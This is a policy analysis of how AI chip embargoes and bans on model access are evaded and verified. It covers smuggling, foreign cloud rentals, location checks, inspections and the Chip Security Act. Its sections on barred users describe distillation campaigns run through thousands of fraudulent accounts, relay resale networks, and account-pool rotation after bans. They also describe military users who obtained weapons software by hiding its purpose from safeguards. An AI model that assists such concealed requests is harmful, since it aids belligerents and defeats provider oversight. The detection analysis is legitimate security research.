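The detection rate is also a share of all diverted computing power, not the risk on a single shipment. Investigators who catch a regular smuggler often uncover earlier deliveries. If each shipment carries a 5 percent chance of exposure, someone who makes 20 has a 64 percent chance of being caught eventually. That might deter someone who plans to smuggle repeatedly, but not someone who sets up a company for a single large order.

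More enforcement staff could raise these chances. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement. Congress has since approved another $44 million for BIS to combat illegal technology exports, and the administration has asked for enough positions in 2027 to double the workforce devoted to export controls. Rybicki warned that most investigations take years, so new cases may not lead to charges until much later.

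### Results by each standard of success

The controls on Russia and China did not stop supply. Ukrainian investigators still find recent US components in Russian weapons. Even by Epoch AI's low estimate, China obtained controlled chips equivalent to 290,000 H100s, enough for several very large data centres.

Both sets of controls did better at reducing supply. Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell by more than half for an extended period, while its need for them grew. If Russia wanted 50 percent more than it bought before the war but got only half the prewar amount, it received a third of what it wanted. Much of what it received came from China, which never joined the embargo, so those goods were not leakage. Better verification could reduce only the leakage, such as Western circuits passing through Hong Kong.

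Epoch AI's figures imply that smuggling increased China's computing power by about half, from roughly 1.3 million to 2 million H100-equivalents. Even with the smuggled chips, China had only about 9 percent of the world total. The controls probably explain part of that small share, since many Chinese companies would have bought more Nvidia chips if they could. Nobody knows how many more, so leakage is impossible to calculate with confidence. It was 22 percent if China would have bought 3 million H100-equivalents of the banned chips, and 66 percent if it would have bought 1 million.

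The controls raised costs in China, where buyers often paid 1.5 to 2 times the original price. The evidence for Russia is less clear, because its large premium on Chinese goods shrinks to less than 50 percent when compared with world prices. Prices in neither country were high enough to end the trade. Russia also increased its output of some weapons despite importing fewer components. John Hardie, a Russia specialist at FDD, told The Cipher Brief that evasion had helped Russia expand production of cruise and ballistic missiles more than Western governments initially expected.

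## Barred users of rented computing and AI models

People barred from a service have to keep evading the ban, because the provider can search its records and close their accounts at any time, whereas a chip has to be smuggled across a border only once. An account's records contain an email address, a payment method, a network address and a pattern of use, none of which proves who is using the account or which government that person works for.

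Cloud companies and model providers see different parts of what a customer does. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical ability. A model provider has to process the text of every request, so it can filter requests automatically. It may notice a customer asking for missile guidance software, while a cloud company might see only that its chips are in use.

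### Rented computing

The largest known rentals by Chinese companies broke no US law when the parties agreed to them. In December 2025 the technology company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the deal amounts to

15,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 34,000 H100-equivalents.

This one contract provides about 5 percent as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

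Tan also reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, remotely used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities sought access to restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. The figure covers attempts, so it does not show how much computing any of them obtained.

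These customers did not need to hide, because US law allowed them to rent the chips, even in data centres inside the United States. The remote access rule of November 2026 changes this for foreign data centres. Tencent's deal is 45 times the rule's threshold, and INF Tech's rental would be about seven times the threshold if its chips were as fast as B200s. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved computing for five to seven years, so data centre operators that obey the rule may have to give up contracts they were counting on.

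The earlier rentals were legal, which is partly why journalists learned about them. If Chinese companies now rent through shell companies or split their work among several data centres, fewer cases will become public. A drop in reported rentals after November 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the rentals had stopped.

### Accounts that Anthropic traced to Chinese companies

No general US export rule covers access to AI models, so most barred users are barred by the providers themselves. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Other providers are less strict. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent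 companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal. OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba in June 2026.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges, each a request and an answer. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic concluded that the companies were distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers.

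Anthropic first looked for accounts that behaved alike. Some of DeepSeek's shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. It then used network addresses and the data attached to requests to identify who was using the accounts. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public plans for new products. In some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms.

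Anthropic said it was highly confident in these findings, but outsiders cannot easily check them because they are based on the company's own records. Anthropic also competes with the three developers, and it argued that the findings strengthened the case for export controls, which it already supported.

Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that none of the three companies had replied to CNN's request for comment. DeepSeek had not publicly answered a similar accusation from OpenAI either. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. The settlement has no bearing on whether the accounts existed, though it affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves.

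#### Larger campaigns

In September 2026 Anthropic reported more campaigns, by seven Chinese AI developers. The table shows how many exchanges its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes to five of the seven. The daily averages are calculated from the report's totals.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
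| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are much larger than in February, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding such accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026).

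After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another pool. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account. Moonshot was harder to spot. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day, which is no more than an ordinary customer might send. To find a campaign like this, a provider has to connect the accounts with one another.

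The requests Moonshot sent to Claude came from its own customers, who believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot showed them Claude's answers. DeepSeek did something similar, and one of the people whose requests it passed on was an IT operator handling data from a Russian agency associated with the Defence Ministry. Someone working for a state at war can apparently get help from a barred model without knowing it.

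### The resale market

Most barred users are not AI developers. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market that serves students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. They connect through relays (also called transfer stations), servers that pool many accounts and pass on customers' requests. The model provider sees the relay but not the person using it.

Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, reports that about six tenants of one Beijing office building sell access to American models, and that such resellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* repeats a South Korean newspaper's report that tens of thousands of resellers operate across China, but this figure is hard to check.

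Barred users can buy access to Claude for as little as 10 percent of the official rate, so some pay less than permitted users. Prices are low partly because sellers exploit promotional offers and sometimes use stolen cards or login details. Smuggled chips sell at a markup, but the ban on model access does not even raise the price for ordinary users.

A relay's operator can also read everything its customers send, and Anthropic found that some operators saved the exchanges and sold them to AI developers. An army would have good reason to mind this, even if a student may not.

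#### Counting the relays

Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, tried to measure the market from outside. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, nearly all running one of two publicly available programs (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). They later raised the count to more than 80,000. The increase does not show that the market grew by that much, because further searching may have found relays that already existed.

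The relays were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11 percent of them, so no single hosting company could shut down most of the market. The researchers saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong to a cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States. They could not tell how many people were connecting, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

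The researchers also could not read the requests or answers. They saw 17 relays send about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and receive 1.4 gigabytes back, which they thought could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. The traffic could also come from ordinary programming, because coding tools often send a model many files and get back a few changed lines. The count is good evidence that a large resale network exists, but it does not show how much of the traffic was for distillation or whether any of it was military.

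#### The US government's advisory

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made their own accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies concluded that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

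The advisory supports Anthropic's account, but some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the models it lists as copied include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also states that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But the report Anthropic published the same week mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable that Z.ai abandoned. In July, Shen (2026) had reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claims about Kimi K3.

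China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, but complains that the companies did it covertly, through false accounts on a service closed to them.

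### How distillation works

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. The student's developer collects a large number of questions in areas where it wants the student to improve.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It adjusts the student's parameters to make the student more likely to produce the same answers.

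For each token in the teacher's answer, the training procedure calculates a penalty:

penalty = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher used. If p is 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. If training raises p to 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.22. Repeating this over millions of answers changes how the student responds to new questions as well as those in the training data.

The teacher model can also grade answers. DeepSeek had Claude do this against a set of criteria, and a developer can use such grades to reward a student model for better answers. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable because it helps the student learn a method. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

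A provider can close the account used to question its model, but it cannot remove what the student model has learned from the answers, because the student's parameters are on another company's computers. If the student's developer publishes it as an open-weight model, a belligerent that never had an account with the original provider can download it.

The timing of a cut-off therefore matters. At Alibaba's peak rate, a developer could collect in under six days as many exchanges as all three companies in the February case collected in total. A provider that took two weeks to notice would stop the campaign after the developer had gained most of the benefit. Cutting off access would still prevent the student model from learning from newer teacher models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours,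 which suggests it valued access to the latest model.

It is uncertain how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these companies collected can produce significant improvements. But distillation also takes many chips, and some of the researchers who doubted the claims about Kimi K3 pointed to its technical innovations.

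The military concern is that a student model may gain the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic reports that distillation can improve a model's abilities in biology and cyberattacks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Just Security argues for government action because China encourages civilian companies to share technology with its armed forces, which could gain such abilities that way.

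### Whether country bans fail

This evidence could mean that banning a country's users does not work. According to ASIS International, a US House committee found in April 2026 that Chinese users and companies had kept their access through intermediaries after American developers tightened their controls. Qian describes how sellers have developed a way around each new control, from phone verification to live face checks.

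On the other reading, the detected accounts show that a model provider can verify more than a chip seller can. Anthropic counted the exchanges, identified some of the people involved and learned what they wanted from Claude. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. In chip smuggling cases, such findings have often come long after delivery. UN panels and others investigating weapons programmes have had to work from public sources and recovered hardware.

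Both readings can be correct, because the resale market is evidence about prevention and the traced accounts are evidence about detection. Nobody knows what share of barred use providers detect. Anthropic's monitoring in February was very good if the 16 million exchanges it found were out of 20 million, but it missed 92 percent if there were 200 million. Team Cymru's count is not enough to determine the share, because one relay can serve a single programmer or thousands of customers.

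A provider's monitoring also differs from independent verification. Anthropic chooses what to investigate and publish, and no outside body checks whether it missed or ignored other accounts. Anthropic has shown more interest than some competitors in finding barred Chinese users. A less concerned provider could keep them as paying customers, though it would lose money on those who used stolen cards.

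Providers have been better at catching barred organisations than barred individuals. Anthropic could connect thousands of accounts to Alibaba because they behaved alike. It could not reliably determine a single user's nationality, so it responded to the June 2026 order by shutting off access for everyone. It can now require users whose accounts look suspicious to prove their identity, and ban those who fail, but this misses barred users whose accounts don't look suspicious.

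### What would differ for a state at war

Nearly all the evidence about the scale of barred use concerns China, which has a huge number of programmers and several companies trying to build leading models. A smaller state at war would probably not need to distil a model, since it could download an open-weight one. It might want a better model only for particular jobs, such as writing weapons software, finding security flaws or summarising intelligence, which take far fewer exchanges than distillation.

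Anthropic's September report includes some cases of this kind. One account linked to Iran, a belligerent in 2026, used Claude to turn public information about US naval forces into targeting recommendations. It also collected known security flaws in equipment used on ships. The Siasat Daily's *Iran used Claude to track US warships, plan Khamenei's funeral* notes that Anthropic did not say whether Iran had used any of this in an operation. Two Iranian units associated with domestic security agencies used 16 accounts between them to build surveillance tools.

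A small team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, but eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic believed the team was not part of the Russian state and could not confirm the members' claims of government funding.

These users needed between one and 16 accounts, compared with thousands for Alibaba. Suppose a provider has a 5 percent chance each day of finding and banning any given account. A developer with 3,500 accounts would have to replace about 175 a day, while a military team with a single account would have to replace it about every 20 days. This probably understates the difference, because thousands of similar accounts are easier to detect than one.

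For such small users, filters that examine each request may matter more than the ban on their country. In northern Yemen, a group developing guided rockets got past Anthropic's regional ban, but Claude's safeguards blocked many of its requests. The group still got enough help to work on guidance software, partly by hiding what the software was for. When a test firing apparently failed, its members went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic then banned them, but, as with distillation, the ban could not undo the help they had already received, and they had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

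A belligerent with less money could still use AI models, because relays sell access cheaply. Rented computing is more expensive. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 per chip, so 300 B200s would cost $24 million on the same terms. Many states at war could pay that, and the order's aggregate TPP of 10.8 million would be below the November rule's threshold. Finding a willing supplier might be harder than finding the money. Data centres have a strong commercial reason to please a customer like Tencent, and banks may refuse payments from a country under sanctions.

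A state fighting the United States or one of its allies could also reveal its plans to the provider through its own requests. Tan points out that US law lets the government collect intelligence about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, and he presents this as a possible benefit of letting Chinese companies keep renting. Anthropic shared what it found about the Iranian naval account with the US authorities.

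The provider might also make its answers worse on purpose. The September advisory recommends subtly changing responses to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can switch these users to weaker models without telling them. A provider could treat a suspected military user the same way. An engineer who relied on altered code for a missile might not discover the problem until the missile failed.

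These risks give armies a reason to keep their most sensitive work on models they run themselves. A Chinese military researcher whom Anthropic detected seems to have used both a rented model and one run in-house. The researcher used Claude to build software for suppressing an opponent's air defences, with default targets in Taiwan, and connected the software to a separate model on an internal network.

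## What each method of verification would add

Verifying an embargo on AI chips requires finding out where the chips are, who holds them and what they are used for. Avellar and Grunewald assessed ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year. They rated how well each method would detect violations and how much access it needs to a company's premises or records.

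| What it checks | Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| Location | On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Location | Inspection through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Location | Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Location | Random requests to send chips back | High | Relatively invasive |
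| Location | Signal delay | High | Not invasive |
| User | Enhanced customer identity checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| User | Audits of those identity checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Use | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Not invasive |
| Use | Audits of computing sold | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The researchers rated a method high if state-backed buyers, companies using shell firms and professional smugglers would all find it difficult to evade, and low if one moderately resourced violator could defeat it alone. They based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods.

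All three methods with a high rating are for checking the location of chips. The tools for verifying an embargo on rented computing are weaker, because a front company can use chips on a belligerent's behalf while the chips stay where they should be.

### Location from signal delay

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. In a delay check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with its key, and the server measures how long this took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so

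maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2.

A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 100 km of the landmark.

Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the method works by ruling out that a chip is farther away than it should be. If the landmark is 600 km from the border of an embargoed country, a reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km of the landmark, so it cannot be across the border. A reply after 10 milliseconds only puts it within 1,000 km, so it could be in the embargoed country or close to the landmark on a slow connection.

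A smuggler can easily delay a reply, but that makes the chip look farther away, which doesn't help hide that it has left. Making it look nearer is much harder, though Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways to do it. One is to use a faster connection than the verifier expects. Ordinary internet traffic takes winding routes, so a direct private fibre line could fool a verifier who assumes typical internet speeds. Radio signals in air are faster still, travelling about 300 km per millisecond compared with 200 in fibre. A cautious verifier would use the radio figure and conclude from a 1-millisecond reply only that the chip is within 150 km.

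The other way is to take control of a landmark server and falsify its measurements. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could also answer from an ordinary computer in the permitted country. These attacks take far more skill than forging a shipping document, but a state at war might have people who can do it. The high rating therefore seems better justified for smugglers than for intelligence services.

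Satellite navigation would give a more precise position than signal delay, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that its signals are easier to fake and often do not get through data centre walls. Brass and Aarne conclude in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that signal delay is precise enough for export controls. Avellar and Grunewald cite Brass and Aarne's estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Developers have already demonstrated a basic version on H100s.

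Delay checks cannot find a chip that is in a crate, switched off or disconnected from the internet. They therefore depend on a register of which chips should reply. Without one, an official would not notice that 500 chips in Malaysia had failed to reply, and would not know to send an inspector.

### Inspection by sampling

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If they choose chips at random from a data centre's inventory, the chance of finding at least one missing is

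1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked).

If 5 percent of the chips a site is supposed to have are missing, checking for 60 of them at random gives a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one missing. The chance is about the same whether the site is supposed to have 5,000 chips or 100,000.

| Share of chips missing | Chance that 60 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
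|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |

At a site with 100,000 chips, an inspector who checked 60 would more likely than not fail to notice that 1,000, or 1 percent, were missing.

The formula also assumes that each check is independent. Smugglers usually move whole servers, which often hold eight chips each, so an inspector who opens eight servers and checks all 64 chips inside has a sample of eight servers, not 64 independent chips. With 5 percent of the servers missing, the chance of finding a gap falls to about 34 percent. Inspectors should therefore spread their sample across the building, and should choose the chips themselves rather than let the host choose them.

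#### Notice and authenticity

A host with a week's warning of an audit can borrow chips from another site or fill the empty racks with lookalikes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the "periodic" audits in the US bill need not be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the bill's wording does support this reading.

The frequency of inspections also matters. If inspectors visit on the same date every year, a host can send the chips away the day after a visit and have almost twelve months before the next one, by which time the war may be over.

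Inspectors must also establish that each item they check is a working chip of the right type. In the Super Micro case, fake servers allegedly deceived inspectors. If 5 percent of a site's chips are missing, 60 checks have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fraud. That chance drops to 26 percent if the host has replaced all the missing chips with dummies that an inspector recognises only one time in ten. Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining labels for tampering and testing that the equipment runs. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and use its key to verify its identity, but this takes longer than reading a serial number.

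Inspectors may have reasons not to look closely. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*, Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections to their local salespeople, who have an incentive to keep selling. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

#### Cheaper substitutes for a visit

With random return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office, instead of inspecting them on site. Owners would have to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send a chip from somewhere else. The same arithmetic applies, so 60 requests to a buyer who has diverted 5 percent of its chips would probably reveal that some are missing.

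Returning chips would cause little disruption. In a study of 1,056 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, operators already replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who can spot a fake, and BIS does not yet have a register from which to choose chips.

Video inspections also save travel, but they give the host more opportunities to deceive auditors. A host could use AI to generate convincing live video of a full server room. Auditors can make this harder by asking staff to do unexpected things, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code, and by using cameras that cryptographically sign their footage.

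### What BIS could check

If BIS used a tenth of its roughly 1,500 yearly end-use checks for AI chips and sampled 60 chips each time, it would examine 9,000 chips at 150 sites. Megaspeed alone has imported at least 136,000 chips. Because inspectors can sample chips instead of checking every one, the main constraint is how many buyers and buildings they can reach, especially in Southeast Asia, where BIS has only one officer.

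CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), an opinion article by an analyst at FDD, puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025. This is about 5 percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald expect this would still leave BIS short of resources, so they favour letting it accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

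More inspections would make smugglers more likely to be caught. In the earlier B300 example, the break-even chance of detection was 22.5 percent. If inspectors visited a quarter of all sites each year without warning and had a 95 percent chance of finding a gap at each, the yearly chance of detection would be about 24 percent. That is just enough to make smuggling unprofitable on average, but only if every violator they found paid the maximum penalty.

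Delay checks need far fewer people than inspections. At the highest estimate, a landmark network would cost less than 3 percent of the requested BIS budget, and chip makers could pay for it. The most sensible approach is to check most chips automatically and send inspectors only when a chip fails to respond or responds too slowly.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to put in the annual defence bill, would require exported data-centre chips to have a "chip security mechanism". Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a version of the bill in June. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has illegally gone to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the Commerce Secretary names. That second category would let the government add a new belligerent quickly. The bill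 lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable;
- delay checks with a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that gives the Secretary significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The options differ greatly in strength. Declarations resemble the paperwork of an unverified embargo, although US companies that make them must show that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. The Secretary can require different mechanisms by region and company, so BIS could require delay checks where diversion is most likely and accept declarations elsewhere.

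The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The table assumes that this happens on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress recommending mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, and mechanisms required on exports | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First review of possible improvements | 2 years | December 2028 |
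| Improved mechanisms, if the Secretary wants them | 2 years after the review | December 2030 |

Rehman notes that the May 2025 version of the bill allowed only 180 days for the main requirement. The June 2026 version is also weaker on reporting than the one a House committee passed in March. The March text required the Secretary to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted location, whereas the June text makes this optional. Without such reports, BIS might not learn that chips had stopped responding. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that the bill changed little before its inclusion in the defence package.

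The June text does not direct the Secretary to require changes to a chip's hardware, or any feature that could disable it remotely. The Secretary can also waive requirements that would put an undue burden on US competitiveness, among other conditions. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt, including modules like the Jetson Orins found in Russian weapons.

#### Whether the technology is ready

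In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill's requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also want companies to validate the technology at global scale before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22, because companies are unlikely to deploy a tracking system worldwide until they have to. It also cites Nvidia's earlier statement that location-verification software was "technically feasible to develop".

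Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist and a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives were more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that in technical discussions they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. He has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, but independent experts Reuters interviewed in 2025 agreed that the technology already existed.

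Nvidia's later conduct also supports Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips during BIS audits. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if all were as fast as B200s, they would provide only about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

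Fleet Intelligence runs a program on the customer's servers that sends data to an Nvidia cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the system can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, but not of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia has not specified when the requirement starts or exactly how audits will establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. The industry's claim that tracking cannot work is therefore weak, but it has a stronger objection that nobody has shown how well tracking works against determined smugglers across millions of chips.

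### Customer identity checks

Sellers already ask buyers for basic details such as their name, address and accounts. The enhanced checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose for high-risk sales go further:

1. The seller records the buyer's owners and their shares, its directors, the intended use and the address where the chips will run.
2. It compares these names with US lists of restricted companies and people, using software that searches corporate records for hidden links.
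3. It signs a form stating that it has found no warning signs or has resolved them, and sends the form to BIS.

Checking buyers' ownership in databases would probably catch a Dubai company with a Russian parent. It could easily miss a company registered last month with a local resident as its owner, because the databases would contain nothing suspicious. The checks also happen before the sale, so they do not show what an honest buyer does with the chips two years later.

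Audits of sellers' checks on buyers are aimed at sellers who prefer not to know who their buyers are. BIS could match each seller's forms with its export licences and shipping records, and ask why a buyer of 2,000 chips had no form. A signed form would also make it harder for the seller to plead ignorance if the buyer turned out to be a front.

Even good identity checks produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of a cloud company's 10,000 customers are fronts for a belligerent, and a check flags 90 percent of fronts but also 2 percent of honest customers. It would flag 9 fronts and about 200 honest customers, so only about 4 percent of the flagged customers would be fronts. Someone would have to investigate every flagged customer, and the company would lose business if it turned them all away instead.

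Cloud companies have to keep checking customers' identities after they sign up, because customers can increase their use or share their access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. Providers would not need to see the customer's data or code.

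### Audits of computing sold

An audit of computing sold checks how much a cloud company has supplied to each customer. The auditor compares records of which chips each customer used with bills and usage data, and calculates

computing used = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips.

Suppose a customer rents 700 H100s for 30 days and achieves 40 percent of their peak speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The total is

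10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million × 700 ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations.

This is about 7 percent of the amount of training computing above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The November 2026 US rule on remote access limits how much chip capacity a data centre supplies to companies from embargoed countries. To check compliance, an auditor would need to know how many chips these companies have at one time, regardless of how much they use them. A company that rented 1,000 H100s and left them idle would use almost no computing but would still be over the threshold.

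An auditor can test whether a data centre's sales records are complete by comparing them with its electricity use. A data centre with 2,000 chips has 1.44 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the owner reports selling 900,000 but electricity use suggests that the chips were busy almost all the time, nearly 540,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 750 chips running all month. The owner may have used them itself, but the auditor can ask who did.

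The method is weakest when a customer splits its work among data centres. If a company stays under the threshold at each of ten unconnected data centres, every audit will show a lawful amount. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. This would reveal the company's total use unless it used a different front at each data centre, so the audits also depend on reliable identity checks.

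Audits are also better at showing how much computing a customer uses than what it is used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and recognising AI training is much easier than telling whether a model is for an army. Avellar and Grunewald propose reports twice a year, which might be too slow to stop a customer who needs the computing for only a few weeks.

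### Starlink terminals in Ukraine

A provider that controls a service can use verification to cut off equipment it has not approved, as SpaceX did during the war in Ukraine. SpaceX did not sell its Starlink satellite internet to Russia, but Russian forces got terminals through intermediaries and used them at the front, including on attack drones. In early 2026 SpaceX first restricted fast-moving terminals, which affected the drones. In February it and the Ukrainian government introduced a register of approved terminals and cut off all others in Ukraine.

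Ukraine checked who owned each terminal. Civilians registered theirs at government service centres, companies used an official website, and the armed forces had their own procedure. Unregistered terminals stopped working, so officials did not have to find each Russian one, as they usually would under an embargo. Some Ukrainian users who had not registered in time also lost their connection.

Russian units lost the Starlink links they had used to control drones and coordinate troops. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, called the effect on Russian command a catastrophe and said that assaults had stopped in many places. He had an interest in presenting the measure as a success, but Russian military bloggers also complained of serious disruption. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, judged that Ukrainian counterattacks later that month probably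 took advantage of the lost links. The Russian government was restricting the messaging app Telegram at the same time, which also disrupted its troops' communications, so the loss of Starlink was probably not the only cause of the disruption.

Russian forces adapted by using radio links, cables and other satellite services, which were generally slower or harder to move. The register had made stolen or smuggled terminals useless on their own, so the Russians also tried to get past the identity check by having Ukrainians register terminals for them. Ukrainian officials warned that Russia was pressuring the families of prisoners of war to do this.

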